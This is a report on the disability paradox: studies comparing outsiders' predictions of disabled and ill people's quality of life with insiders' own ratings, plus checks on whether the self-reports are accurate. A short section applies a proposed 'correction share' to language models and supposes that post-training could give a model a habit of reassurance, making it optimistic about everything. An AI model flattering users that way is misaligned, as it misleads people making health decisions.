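# The Disability Paradox: Does Testimony Correct Outsiders' Misjudgments, in People and in Language Models?

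## What the disability paradox is and why it can test testimony

Hemodialysis keeps people with kidney failure alive by using a machine to clean their blood. Most patients have it three times a week, for about three hours each time. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) asked 49 healthy people to imagine living this way and estimate their average mood on a scale from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Their estimates averaged −0.38. Forty-nine dialysis patients, matched to the healthy group on age, sex, race and education, rated their own mood in a typical week at an average of 0.78.

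The disability paradox is the finding that many people with a disability or serious illness report a good quality of life when people without the condition expect a poor one. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, used the phrase for the question of why this happens. Here, an insider is someone who has the condition in question, and an outsider is someone who doesn't and judges it from imagination, observation or hearsay. A doctor who has treated patients for thirty years can still be an outsider, and *Disability, Quality of Life, and Vitalism in End-of-Life Care* uses "disability paradox" only for the gap between the views of disabled people and those of health professionals.

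The paradox concerns outsiders' predictions and does not imply that disability makes no difference to how well people live. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026), most disabled people report a high quality of life, much higher than nondisabled people estimate. The entry also reports that in most studies disabled people rate their lives somewhat lower than nondisabled people rate their own, and much lower for certain disabilities. So outsiders who expect some loss are often right, but they tend to overestimate it.

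Mistakes of this size affect decisions about health care. Riis and colleagues give the example of a patient who puts off a helpful operation because they overestimate how miserable life would be with a colostomy (a surgical opening through which the bowel empties into a bag). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy links the assumption that disabled people are badly off to the denial of life-saving treatment to some disabled infants, and to health services valuing disabled lives less when they set priorities.

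### Belief, testimony and a check

Disability is an unusual test of testimony because researchers can measure both what outsiders believe and what insiders say, and can also partly check whether the insiders' account is accurate. By contrast, if a convert says that faith has made her happy and a skeptic doubts it, it is hard to think of a measurement, beyond her testimony and his opinion, that would show who is nearer the truth.

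The dialysis study measured all of these on one scale. The researchers considered that the patients' cheerful summaries might be wrong. Patients might overstate their well-being to avoid seeming like complainers to their caregivers, or they might remember a few good moments and forget long stretches of moderate gloom. If so, their mood from hour to hour should fall well below their own estimates, and the healthy group's bleak guess could be about right. The researchers therefore gave everyone a handheld computer that recorded their mood through the day for a week. The patients' recorded mood averaged 0.70. Their estimate of a typical week was 0.78 before the recording and 0.61 after it. The healthy group's recorded mood averaged 0.83, which was not a statistically significant difference from the patients' average. Exaggeration by the patients can therefore explain very little of the gap of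 more than a full point between their estimates and the healthy group's guess.

The check is imperfect because a tap on a screen is still a self-report. Someone who has been ill for years may press "very pleasant" for a feeling that a healthy person would call slightly pleasant. This kind of shift in what a person means by a rating after their circumstances change is called scale recalibration. Riis and colleagues could not rule it out but thought it unlikely, because in related work the gap had persisted on scales designed to resist it. The outsider error is the part of the gap that remains after allowing for faults in the self-reports.

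The patients did seem to get one thing wrong. Asked how they would feel if they had never had kidney disease, they guessed 1.16, well above the 0.83 that the healthy group recorded. They were accurate about how their weeks felt, but they probably overestimated how much worse the illness made them feel. An insider's authority on how life with an illness feels does not automatically extend to how life would have felt without it.

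When outsiders misjudge a condition and insiders can give a usable report of it, researchers can test testimony by letting outsiders hear from insiders, asking them to predict again, and measuring how far their predictions move. Psychologists have mostly attributed the outsiders' error to two causes. One is a failure to foresee hedonic adaptation, the partial or full return of mood and satisfaction toward earlier levels after a change in circumstances. The other is a focusing illusion, in which people overrate one feature of a life because their attention is fixed on it. Neither explanation guarantees that hearing from insiders will help. Riis and colleagues were pessimistic because even patients who had adapted seemed not to realize how far they had done so.

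### Three measures of how a life is going

Surveys of life satisfaction are the simplest tool. The standard question, in the wording that the OECD (2025) recommends to national statistics offices, is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" People answer from 0, "not at all satisfied", to 10, "completely satisfied". The question calls for a considered judgment about a whole life, so a person with a headache can reasonably answer 8. The OECD also advises survey designers to put the question near the start, and especially not straight after questions about health or household finances, which can influence the answer. This matters here because a wheelchair user who has just answered twenty questions about what she cannot do may give a different number from one who answers the satisfaction question first.

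Mood sampling, which researchers call ecological momentary assessment, replaces the summary judgment with many small reports. In the dialysis study, the handheld computer beeped at a random moment in each 90-minute stretch of the day (two-hour stretches for the first few participants). Patients then rated their mood just before the beep by tapping one of five buttons, from very unpleasant to very pleasant. They answered 39 times on average over the week. The method's main advantage is that it requires almost no memory, because people who look back over a long experience tend to give too much weight to its peak and its end.

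To compare these records with the participants' own estimates, the researchers asked people what percentage of a week they would spend at each of the five levels, then multiplied each share by its level and added the results. For example, if a person expected to spend 20% of the week at 2, 40% at 1, 30% at 0 and 10% at −1, their estimated average mood would be 0.4 + 0.4 + 0 − 0.1, or 0.7. People also care about things other than mood, such as achievement, meaning and who they are, and Riis and colleagues note that healthy people may fear illness for its effect on these as well.

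The time trade-off measures a preference. An interviewer asks the respondent to imagine living a set number of years in some state of health, and then looks for the shorter life in full health that the respondent would find equally good. Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues (2013), in *Time trade-off*, give the formula, which amounts to:

value = years in full health accepted ÷ years in the condition

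Suppose a respondent judges that eight years in full health would be just as good as ten years with paraplegia. Her value for paraplegia is then 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8. If she were unwilling to give up any time, it would be 1. Death has a value of 0. Researchers need a different procedure for states that a respondent considers worse than death, because nobody can accept a negative number of years.

Small changes in that procedure affect the result. Most researchers fix the years in the condition and vary the years in full health. Attema and colleagues report that fixing the years in full health and varying the years in the condition generally produces much lower values. They also found that lowering the offer one step at a time produces values 0.10 to 0.15 higher than alternating between high and low offers. A gap of 0.1 between insiders in one study and outsiders in another could therefore come entirely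 from the interview method.

A time trade-off also need not agree with a mood record. A dialysis patient may be in good spirits for most of the week and still be willing to give up two years out of ten for working kidneys. Another may refuse to trade a single month, however poor her days are, because she wants to see her children grow up. A value of 0.8 means that a person would give up a fifth of their time to be rid of a condition, not that they are "80% as happy" with it.

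Of the three measures, this one affects policy most directly, and the people who answer are largely outsiders. For *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026), interviewers put time trade-offs to a representative sample of the UK public in 1,200 interviews covering 102 health states. The results are used to convert patients' answers on the EQ-5D, a standard health questionnaire, into a single number. NICE, the body that judges whether treatments offer the National Health Service enough benefit for their cost, confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it will adopt the new values, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, a notice from the ABPI, the drug industry's trade association. The sample must have included some people who are ill or disabled, but most respondents will have been imagining most of the states they valued. NICE uses the public's values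 deliberately, and its *Better data for better decisions* describes such values as reflecting what society considers important. Whether society should defer to insiders instead is partly a moral question, so the size of the outsiders' error cannot settle it alone.

### The correction share

Saying how far testimony moves an estimate takes a common yardstick, because studies use different scales and start from gaps of different sizes. The correction share expresses the movement as a fraction of the gap:

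correction share = (estimate − outsider prediction) ÷ (insider report − outsider prediction)

Suppose outsiders predict that people with some condition will rate their lives at 4 out of 10, and insiders give an average of 7. A new group of outsiders watches interviews with insiders and predicts 5.5. The share is (5.5 − 4) ÷ (7 − 4) = 0.5, so the interviews closed half the gap. A share of 0 means the estimate equals the outsiders' original prediction, and 1 means it matches the insiders' report. A share above 1 means the estimate is rosier than the insiders' report, and a negative share means it has moved further from that report.

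This share is a measure devised for this report, not an established statistic, and it is valid only when all three figures use the same scale and refer to the same population. If outsiders imagine the first month after a spinal injury, but the insiders were injured ten years ago, the share is meaningless. The share is also unstable when the gap between outsiders and insiders is small. If outsiders say 6.8 and insiders say 7.0, an estimate of 7.4 has a share of 3, even though all three figures are close together.

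A share of 1 means agreement with insiders, which is accurate only if the insiders' report is accurate. In the invented example, if scale recalibration had inflated the insiders' 7 and the right figure was 6, the outsiders' error would be two points instead of three, and the ideal share would be about 0.67. The dialysis figures allow a rough check with real data. If we use the patients' recorded mood of 0.70 as an independent estimate of the right figure, the outsiders' prediction of −0.38 and the insiders' report of 0.78 give an ideal share of 0.93. Replacing 0.78 with the patients' later report of 0.61 gives 1.09. Both shares are close to 1, so the recorded mood roughly agrees with the insiders' reports, though it is uncertain what the buttons meant to the patients who pressed them.

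### Both voices in the training text

The same yardstick can apply to estimates from a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Developers build these models in two main stages. In pretraining, they train the model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. Wrong predictions lead to adjustments in the strengths of the network's connections, and over billions of examples the model picks up patterns of language and a great deal of information about the world. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that predicting a web forum well requires simulating the people on it, including their goals and writing styles, so a pretrained model can continue a text in many voices. Post-training then shapes how the model answers users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes one common method, in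 which developers reward outputs that fit human preferences and penalize those that do not. According to Marks and colleagues, who think their account may be incomplete, post-training refines one character, the helpful assistant that users meet.

Text on this scale includes writing by both insiders and outsiders. A dialysis patient posts about the novel she reads during treatment, and a healthy columnist writes that he could never live like that. A model can learn to predict both passages without learning which writer is the better guide to life on dialysis. When a user asks how good such a life is likely to be, a correction share near 0 would mean the model gives the outsiders' answer, and a share near 1 the insiders'. The share could also fall in between if the model blends the two, or exceed 1 if post-training has given it a habit of reassurance. The possibility of such a habit makes even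 a share of exactly 1 hard to interpret, since a model could reach the insiders' number by being encouraging about everything.

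## Surveys that compare disabled people's ratings with outsiders' predictions

To measure how far outsiders misjudge disabled people's quality of life, researchers need both outsiders' predictions and disabled people's own reports. The interviews that gave the paradox its name collected only the reports. Albrecht and Devlieger held semi-structured interviews with 153 disabled people, and 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. That figure is paradoxical only to someone who would have guessed a much lower one, and the interviews did not measure how common such guesses are.

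Contented and discontented people had similar ideas of what a good life requires. Both groups talked about balancing body, mind and spirit, and about living in harmony with the people and surroundings they depended on. They differed in the means they had to achieve this. According to a summary in *The silver linings of Parkinson's disease*, the contented tended to mention abilities they had kept, new ways of coping and being an inspiration to others, while the discontented often mentioned pain and fatigue.

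### Two objections to the paradox

Koch (2000), in *The illusion of paradox*, replied that there was no paradox. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* (2024) summarizes his reply as saying that social support, money, outlook and ways of coping could explain why so many disabled people say they live well. He expanded this argument in *Quality of Life and the Problem with QALY Researchers* (2005). (A QALY is a year of life weighted for its quality, often using values from time trade-offs.) How well a life goes depends on age, education, work, income, family and expectations, and for disabled people also on things like curb cuts and public transport. A person who knows only the diagnosis lacks most of this information. When sighted people are asked about blindness, they think about not being able to see, because they can reason only from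 their experience of sight. Koch compares them to a teenager who is dating and trying to understand what is good about a successful 20-year marriage.

Koch accepts that disabled people adapt, but he thinks everyone adapts to changes in life and that disability is one example. On this view, only the outsiders' ignorance needs explaining.

Ubel (2005), in *Thoughts on Koch's Postulates*, agreed that outsiders misjudge life with a disability. Ubel is a physician whose research Koch had criticized. He had once shown his colleagues evidence that people with chronic illnesses and disabilities were about as happy as healthy people, and a leader of his institution told him he had done a brilliant job of showing how deeply these people were in denial. But among Ubel's own hundreds of chronically ill patients, a substantial minority had mood disorders and chaotic lives because of their health, and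 most, however they were coping, wanted him to help them function better. When an injury to his own arms stopped him playing the piano for months, he was not miserable, but he still returned to it with new passion. People can be content with a condition and still want to be rid of it, so a survey that measures only contentment won't show whether they want it gone.

In *A Matter of Taste?* (2015), Pols and Limburg argued that Albrecht and Devlieger were wrong to describe people as balancing good against bad when they answer questions about their lives. They interviewed 11 Dutch patients with ALS, a disease that progressively paralyzes the body and kills half of patients within three years of diagnosis. All 11 had a feeding tube or were considering one. As Pols and Limburg read the interviews, the patients asked themselves whether there was still anything they enjoyed or valued, and reported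 that. Mrs. Ralphs, who could no longer get out of bed, talked about the birthday party her children had given her and said that her mind was clear. She had come to treat her paralysis as a given and did not weigh it against the things she enjoyed.

If this is right, insiders and outsiders disagree partly because they are answering different questions. An outsider asked about life with ALS probably weighs the good against the losses, while Mrs. Ralphs was listing what was good. Their answers could then differ without either person being mistaken. Eleven interviews are too few to show how common her way of answering is, and it would not explain the dialysis result, because those patients rated their mood at random moments instead of listing what was good. Still, the possibility is a good reason to be wary of any survey that uses the phrase "quality of life" without saying what it covers.

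Another patient, Piet, had judged the later stages of his illness as an outsider, before he reached them. Early on, he said that he would not want to go on once he needed a feeding tube. He had never wanted a wheelchair either, but by the time of the interview he was asking his wife to push him in one so that they could go out together.

### Emergency staff and spinal cord injury

For *Quality of life following spinal cord injury*, Gerhart, Koziol-McLain and colleagues (1994) sent a questionnaire to 233 emergency nurses, technicians and doctors at three major trauma centers in the United States, and 153 completed it. The staff imagined having a severe spinal cord injury. The researchers compared their answers with those that 128 people with high-level injuries, which paralyze the arms as well as the legs, had given in earlier research.

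Only 18% of the staff thought they would be glad to be alive after a severe spinal injury, while 92% of the survivors said they were. Similarly, 17% of the staff expected their quality of life to be average or better, while 86% of the survivors rated theirs that way. These beliefs could affect treatment. If they were injured, 22% of the staff would want nothing done to keep them alive, and another 23% would want only pain relief. Forty-one percent of the staff said that efforts to resuscitate people with severe spinal injuries were too aggressive.

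We can't tell from those percentages whether the injury makes life any worse, because they don't include how the staff felt about their own lives. *Uninformed Consent* (Gerhart and Corbet, 1995) reports this for self-esteem. The staff responded to eight statements twice, once as themselves and once imagining that they had quadriplegia (paralysis of all four limbs). The table paraphrases the statements and gives the percentages who agreed.

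| Statement | Staff, as they are | Survivors | Staff, imagining the injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being a person of worth | 98 | 95 | 55 |
| Having several good qualities | 98 | 98 | 81 |
| Having a positive outlook | 96 | 91 | 57 |
| Being satisfied with oneself overall | 95 | 72 | 57 |
| Tending to feel like a failure | 5 | 9 | 33 |
| Having little to take pride in | 6 | 12 | 33 |
| Sometimes feeling useless | 50 | 73 | 91 |
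| Sometimes feeling no good whatsoever | 26 | 39 | 83 |

The survivors answered less favorably than the staff on seven of the eight statements and equally on the other. Across all eight, their answers averaged about 10 percentage points less favorable than the staff's own. The staff had correctly imagined a drop, but they put it at about 36 points, nearly four times the actual difference.

The size of the error varied by question. The staff expected a fall of 38 points in satisfaction with oneself, and the actual difference was 23, so they were more right than wrong. They expected a fall of 43 points in the sense of being a person of worth, and the difference was 3. Perhaps paralysis does leave many people frustrated with what they can do, and the outsiders' larger mistake was assuming it would also make them feel worthless.

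However, the two groups differed in more than the injury. The staff all had jobs in health care, so work and income may explain some of the 10-point difference. Emergency staff also see people with spinal injuries in the first hours after the injury. If the staff pictured those hours and the survivors described life years later, the two groups were judging different periods.

### What most doctors think

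*Physicians' Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care* (Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger survey, conducted in 2019 and 2020 with a random sample of US physicians in seven specialties. Of the 1,225 eligible physicians, 714 completed the questionnaire, a response rate of 61% after weighting. Physicians rated how the overall quality of life of people with significant disability compares with that of people without disability, on a scale from "a lot better" to "a lot worse". The paper reports that 82.4% answered "a little worse" or "a lot worse", a figure that is easy to misread because it combines the two answers.

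Iezzoni and colleagues call this finding troubling and suggest that many physicians may hold biased views. But the figure combines physicians who answered "a little worse" with those who answered "a lot worse". The first group may have been correct, since most studies find a somewhat lower average among disabled people, while the second may well have been wrong, depending on the disability. The figure therefore shows which way physicians lean but not how large their error is. The question also covered every kind of significant disability at once, from deafness to serious mental illness.

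Familiarity with disability seemed to matter little. Among physicians who had a significant disability themselves or in their family, 84.0% answered "worse", compared with 81.7% of other physicians. Among those who had left medical school at least 20 years before, 81.7% did, compared with 84.4% of more recent graduates. Neither difference was statistically significant. Years of contact with disabled people might still have moved some physicians from "a lot worse" to "a little worse", but this wouldn't show in a figure that combines the two answers. Doctors also see patients mainly when something has gone wrong, so even a long career may show them few of their patients' ordinary days.

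Iezzoni and colleagues find the idea of a disability paradox somewhat outdated, because it assumes that nondisabled people have the authority to define a good life. They also think disabled patients should not have to prove the quality of their lives to get equal treatment. Both points are compatible with measuring how wrong the doctors are.

*Attitudes of healthcare professionals towards persons with disabilities* (2026), a review covering 2015 to 2025, still finds negative attitudes and misconceptions among professionals. It also notes that people who say they accept disabled patients may show bias on indirect tests. But attitudes differ from predictions. A doctor may be kind to every disabled patient and still guess that they would rate their satisfaction with life at 3 out of 10.

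### Locked-in syndrome and Down syndrome

People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralyzed and unable to speak, usually because of a brainstem stroke. Many communicate by blinking or moving their eyes. Outsiders probably dread few conditions more.

For *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome* (2011), Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association. They asked people to rate their well-being on a scale where +5 was the best period of their own life before the syndrome and −5 was their worst period ever. The researchers chose this scale to discourage people from comparing themselves with other patients or making allowances for their circumstances. Of the 65 people analyzed, 47 (72%) gave a rating of 0 or above, which the researchers counted as happy. The median rating was +3 in this group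 and −4 among the other 18 people.

The result is uncertain because most of the people invited are missing from it. Of the 168, 91 replied (54%), and the researchers had to exclude 26 of those for incomplete answers, which left 65 people, 39% of those invited. The proportion of happy people among the 168 could be anywhere from 28%, if everyone missing was unhappy, to 89%, if everyone missing was happy. Bruno and colleagues thought that most of the likely biases would make the results too positive. The people whose replies they excluded reported more pain than those they kept, and those who never replied may have been the worst off. Fernando Vidal, a historian and medical anthropologist, raised the same worry in Inverse, an online magazine. Caregivers also had to help with the answers, and a person who depends on someone for everything may not want to tell them that life is unbearable.

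Even 28% would refute the belief that nobody could be happy in this state, though it would not support the "happy majority" in the paper's subtitle. Only half of the happy respondents wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped. Perhaps the others were content with their lives but did not want to risk a worse one, or perhaps "happy" overstates a rating of 0 or 1.

The same problem is worse in the best-known survey of people with Down syndrome. Skotko and colleagues surveyed 284 people aged 12 and over through the mailing lists of nonprofit Down syndrome organizations. Medical Xpress (2011) reported that 99% said they were happy with their lives, 97% liked who they were and 96% liked how they looked. The estimated response rate was 17%, and families who join such organizations and return a questionnaire are probably coping better than most. The respondents' average age was 23,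 and 84% lived with one or both parents or guardians, so some may have answered with a parent nearby.

A result of 99% is also too close to the maximum to show whether people with Down syndrome are happier than their neighbors, or which of them are happier than others. On the question about friends, which was more informative, 86% said they could make friends easily, and most of those who found it hard lived in isolating situations.

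Neither survey collected predictions from outsiders, so neither measures how accurately outsiders predict disabled people's ratings. Both provide disabled people's own ratings, with a wide margin of uncertainty.

### How much difference disability makes

Ideally, a national statistics office would ask a large random sample the standard question about life satisfaction, publish separate averages for disabled and nondisabled people, and ask another sample to guess both averages. The surveys of clinicians did nothing like this, and the figures quoted for the whole population often measure something other than life satisfaction.

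*Explaining the disability paradox* (Fellinghauer, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2012) cites an Australian government survey from 2007–08 in which 40% of people with a severe or profound impairment rated their health as good, very good or excellent. That share is surprisingly high, but it is still a minority, and health is only one part of how a life is going. Gill's (1999) collection of research findings, published on a disability advocacy website, includes a 1973 study by Cameron and colleagues that found no difference in life satisfaction, frustration or mood between 190 physically disabled people and 195 nondisabled people. Gill was collecting evidence against the idea that it is reasonable to want to die because of an extensive disability, so her selection is unlikely to be representative.

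The comparison of emergency staff with spinal injury survivors therefore shows most clearly both the real difference and the much larger imagined one, but for self-esteem and not for life satisfaction. The dialysis study fits the same pattern, since the gap in recorded mood was small but the guesses were much gloomier.

If Koch is right, the real difference should depend heavily on circumstances. Fellinghauer and colleagues looked for this dependence in the Swiss Health Survey, a telephone survey of 18,760 people with a participation rate of 66%. They searched for links between two variables that remain after taking all the others into account. For example, across a whole country, wheelchair users may have more trouble getting around than other people. If that link vanishes when we compare only people whose neighborhoods are equally accessible, the neighborhood must be part of the explanation.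 The researchers used a program to predict each of 20 variables from the other 19, repeated this on different subsets of the data, and kept the links that appeared consistently.

Fellinghauer and colleagues found only an indirect link between impairment and how people rated their health. Impairment was linked to circumstances that included social support, marriage, education, income and paid work. Those circumstances were linked to limits on everyday activities such as shopping, bathing and using public transport, and the limits were linked to perceived health. They illustrate the pattern with two invented men. Tim uses a wheelchair, but with his wife's help and good equipment he can do what he wants. Bob is isolated and cannot find work, so his impairment restricts him in many parts of life.

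The researchers' conclusion that the paradox seems to dissolve once we consider circumstances is too strong, because the paradox is about predictions and nobody in the survey predicted anything about anyone else. Their list of impairments was also very broad, including poor sleep, low energy and a body mass index over 30. Since 71% of the sample had at least one impairment on the list, most of these people were not severely disabled. The survey took place at a single time, so it cannot show whether a good income protects people from the effects of an impairment or a severe impairment reduced their income.

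Among the locked-in patients, income, education, having a partner and living at home did not distinguish the happy from the unhappy. With only 65 people, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect, but such circumstances may also matter less when someone can hardly move. More years with the syndrome, some recovery of speech and the absence of anxiety did predict happiness.

### Pain, depression and anxiety

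Anxiety is similar to pain and fatigue, which Albrecht and Devlieger's discontented respondents had mentioned. *Which factors have an association to the Quality of Life*, a German survey of 1,479 people with spinal cord injuries, found that pain and sleep problems were among the factors most strongly associated with quality of life. Pols and Limburg's explanation is that a patient can treat paralysis as a given and still enjoy a party, but nausea or exhaustion spoils the party itself.

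People with significant disability can rate their health higher than people with very little disability do. For *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* (2021), Mavaddat, Sadler and colleagues interviewed 28 people in England four to six months after a stroke. Eight had significant physical disability and rated their health as good or excellent, while seven had very little disability and rated their health as fair or poor. An outsider judging by visible disability would have expected the seven to give the higher ratings. The seven talked about pain, tiredness, low mood and worry about the future. Worry may not explain the difference between the groups, however, because more than half of each group had at least moderate anxiety on a standard questionnaire. The researchers deliberately chose people from both groups, so the interviews cannot show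 how common either combination is.

So insiders with pain or anxiety tend to report worse lives. To find out whether outsiders underestimate how much worse, we would also need outsiders' predictions about these conditions. They may well underestimate it, because chronic pain is harder to picture than a wheelchair, and imagining pain for a minute is very different from having it interrupt every hour. But Gerhart and Corbet cite research in which health professionals overestimated how much depression and anxiety their patients had. Even so, a doctor could be too quick to assume that a paralyzed patient is depressed and still underestimate how bad depression is for the people who have it.

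These conditions are a useful control. Outsiders are usually too pessimistic about physical disability, so anyone who raises every estimate will seem to have learned something. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outsiders predict a life satisfaction of 4 out of 10 for people with paraplegia and 5 for people with severe depression, and that the insiders' averages are 7 and 3. A judge who has only become more optimistic adds 2 points to both predictions. The estimate for paraplegia rises to 6, a correction share of 0.67, which looks like progress. The estimate for depression rises to 7, which is twice as far from the insiders' average as before, a share of −1. A judge who had learned what each life is like would raise the estimate for paraplegia and lower the one for depression.

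Depression still works as a control if outsiders' predictions about it turn out to be roughly accurate. The correction share is unreliable when the gap between predictions and ratings is that small, but an accurate judge should raise the estimate for paraplegia and leave the one for depression unchanged.

Depression may make people judge everything more negatively, including the parts of their lives that are going well. This hardly matters when researchers measure mood, since a depressed person's low mood is what they want to record, but it might matter when people rate their lives as a whole. Even so, anyone who discounts negative reports as a symptom but accepts positive ones at face value should have a reason for treating them differently.

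### Who gets to answer

The surveys also don't show whether insiders and outsiders mean the same thing by a good rating (the problem of scale recalibration), or whether people become happier with time. Locked-in patients who had lived with the syndrome longer were happier. They may have adapted, or, as Bruno and colleagues point out, unhappy patients may have died sooner, so that more of those who answered the questionnaire were happy. Only studies that follow the same people over time can distinguish these explanations.

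The 92% figure for survivors of spinal cord injury may have a similar limitation, since it leaves out everyone who died, including any who refused treatment in the first weeks. Perhaps only some of those people would have come to feel as the survivors did.

Other insiders are alive but cannot take part. A telephone survey is difficult for people who cannot speak or hear. Mavaddat and colleagues excluded stroke survivors with severe language or cognitive problems, who would have found an interview hard or impossible. Such exclusions are reasonable, but they leave researchers knowing least about the people whose lives outsiders may find hardest to imagine.

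Some patients who seem to be in a vegetative state, awake but unaware, are in fact conscious. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* (Graham, 2021) describes how researchers detect them, for instance by asking a patient to imagine playing tennis and looking for the matching activity in a brain scan. Roughly 15% of patients diagnosed as vegetative can produce such activity when asked. In one survey that Graham cites, 82% of health professionals said they would not want to be kept alive in a vegetative state, and 62% said the same about a minimally conscious state. Graham argues that nobody has shown that the lives of these conscious patients are not worth living, and that those who would let them die bear the burden of proof.

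A few of these patients have answered yes-or-no questions by imagining one thing for yes and another for no. Doctors had thought for 12 years that one man was in a vegetative state, but he told researchers that he was not in pain and that he enjoyed watching hockey on television.

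## Studies that check whether the self-reports are accurate

If insiders overstate how good their lives are, outsiders who adopt their view only replace one mistake with another. In *Misimagining the unimaginable* (*Health Psychology*, 2005), Ubel, Loewenstein and colleagues reviewed several tests, most of them their own, of whether patients' self-reports are accurate. According to the article's abstract, patients misreport their well-being, but its conclusion is that their reports are largely accurate. The tests fit the conclusion better, because the researchers found faults in self-reports but none large enough to account for the disability paradox.

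### What 70 out of 100 means

A person's rating can rise from 50 to 70 out of 100 because she feels better or because the numbers now mean something different to her, which is called scale recalibration. Only recalibration makes the report misleading. *Are They Really That Happy?* (Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a disabled woman who comes to care less about physical activity and more about spiritual pursuits, and who may really be happier as a result. *Whom should we ask?*, a review of arguments about who should value health states, includes another case of real change, in which small daily frustrations no longer much bother a woman with multiple sclerosis.

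Older people seem to judge their health against that of others their own age unless someone tells them not to. In an experiment within the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, Ubel and colleagues had 1,031 people rate their own health from 0 to 100. For some, 100 meant "perfect health". For others it meant perfect health for someone their age, and for the rest it meant perfect health for a 20-year-old. The average rating was about 73 with either of the first two wordings and 65.0 with the last.

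A wheelchair user might likewise answer "for someone in my situation". The experiment doesn't show that disabled people do this, and it concerned ratings of health, not of life as a whole. But it suggests that an unstated standard can add roughly 8 points to a rating.

Lacey and colleagues tested whether patients inflate their ratings in this way by comparing how people rated an illness with where they ranked it. The 2005 review describes an early version with 123 emphysema patients and 142 other people. The published study had 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither, all from an internet survey panel. Participants rated the quality of life in 23 circumstances, including dandruff, a long commute, a bad marriage and paralysis from the neck down, on a scale from 0 (no better than death) to 100 (ideal). They then rated short descriptions of two illnesses, a lung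 condition that leaves a person short of breath after climbing a flight of stairs and diabetes that requires three insulin injections a day.

If a lung patient now simply gives higher numbers to everything, her ratings of the commute and the bad marriage should also rise, and lung disease should keep its place in her ranking. If her view of lung disease itself has improved, it should move up the ranking while her other ratings stay about the same.

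The results matched the second prediction. Lung patients ranked lung disease higher than people with neither illness did, and diabetes patients did the same for diabetes. Yet the three groups' average ratings across the whole list were almost identical, and their highest and lowest ratings were also similar. Each patient group rated the other group's illness no differently from people with neither illness, which suggests that having one illness had not taught them about the other.

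This is good evidence against recalibration, but only in ratings of described conditions. People without either illness gave the lung description an average of 54.4, and the published test statistics imply that lung patients rated it only about 3 points higher. When the same patients rated their own quality of life, the average was 73.0, and it was 72.3 among the 115 who said their condition was about the same as the one described. So most of the gap between 54.4 and 73.0 comes from rating one's own life rather than a described illness. Nobody ranked their own life against the other items, so a patient could rate dandruff and paraplegia as everyone else does and still judge her own life by a more lenient standard.

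Another explanation is that a short description of breathlessness makes even lung patients focus on breathlessness and forget the rest of their week, which would be an example of the focusing illusion. But this can't be a general rule, because diabetes patients rated the description of diabetes about 10 points higher than people with neither illness did, and not much lower than they rated their own lives.

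*It must be awful for them* uses prospect theory to explain how patients and healthy people could value the same condition differently without either group being wrong. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from their current state, and each further step matters less than the one before. Breathlessness on the stairs seems like a large loss to a healthy person because it is the first step down, while for a patient it is the starting point. This explanation is less helpful for predictions of mood, because a record of a dialysis patient's average week can show that someone was wrong to expect it to be unpleasant.

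### Putting on a good front

Patients may also overstate their satisfaction to the people who treat them. To test this, Ubel and colleagues telephoned 256 people with Parkinson's disease and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. They told half that the call came from the clinic where they received care. The others heard only that researchers at a local university were surveying people in the area, and had no reason to think the callers knew about their illness. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) reports that average satisfaction was the same in both groups.

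The patients must have noticed the introduction, because it affected other answers. According to the 2005 review, it changed how they rated their health. Life satisfaction was also more closely correlated with satisfaction with health among those who thought the clinic was calling, presumably because they were thinking more about their illness. But the introduction did not change how satisfied patients said they were with life as a whole.

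Some people might act cheerful with any stranger, whichever institution the stranger works for, and comparing two introductions cannot detect that. But patients might not always exaggerate how happy they are. Loewenstein and Ubel note that it is just as easy to think of reasons for overstating the misery of an illness. For example, a patient who needs more help from her doctor has a reason to overstate hers.

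### Remembering an ordinary week

The dialysis study is a more direct check because Riis and colleagues could compare people's memories of their moods with a record of those moods. At the end of the week, they asked both groups how they had felt during it. The patients remembered an average mood of 0.70 on the scale from −2 to 2, exactly matching their recorded average. The healthy group remembered the week as worse than it had been, recalling an average of 0.60 after recording 0.83.

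People who underestimate their own moods probably underestimate other people's too, which could explain a little of the disability paradox. Before the recording began, the healthy group estimated their own mood in a typical week at 0.67, which was 0.16 below the mood they later recorded. Adding 0.16 to their prediction for life on dialysis raises it from −0.38 to −0.22. That is still 0.92 below the patients' recorded mood, so most of their error was specific to dialysis.

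The two groups' average recorded moods differed by only 0.13 points. With 49 people in each group, that figure is uncertain, and the published statistics are compatible with a real difference of up to about 0.3. Even a difference of 0.3 would be less than a third of the 1.05 points by which the healthy group expected dialysis to lower their mood, and little more than half of the 0.55 points by which the patients thought their illness had lowered theirs.

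The evidence on life satisfaction is weaker. At a tenth of the prompts, people also rated how they felt about their life as a whole, from −3 to 3. The patients averaged 1.1 and the healthy group 1.3. The difference was not statistically significant, but the averages were so imprecise that the study could easily have missed a difference of half a point.

A more serious worry is that cheerful patients were more likely to sign up. Of the 299 patients at the nine dialysis centers, the researchers excluded 45 who were blind, deaf or illiterate, did not speak English or had dementia. Only 35% of the rest agreed to take part. The researchers gave a one-question survey to 126 of those who had declined, and 79% answered. Those who answered rated their average mood at 0.74, slightly above the participants' recorded average. Patients who dropped out of the study had recorded moods similar to the other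 participants' before they left.

Patients missed 28% of the prompts, and might have done so mainly when they felt awful. Riis and colleagues found no sign of this, since people who answered fewer prompts did not report different moods from people who answered more. That is reassuring, but individual patients may still have ignored prompts when they felt worst.

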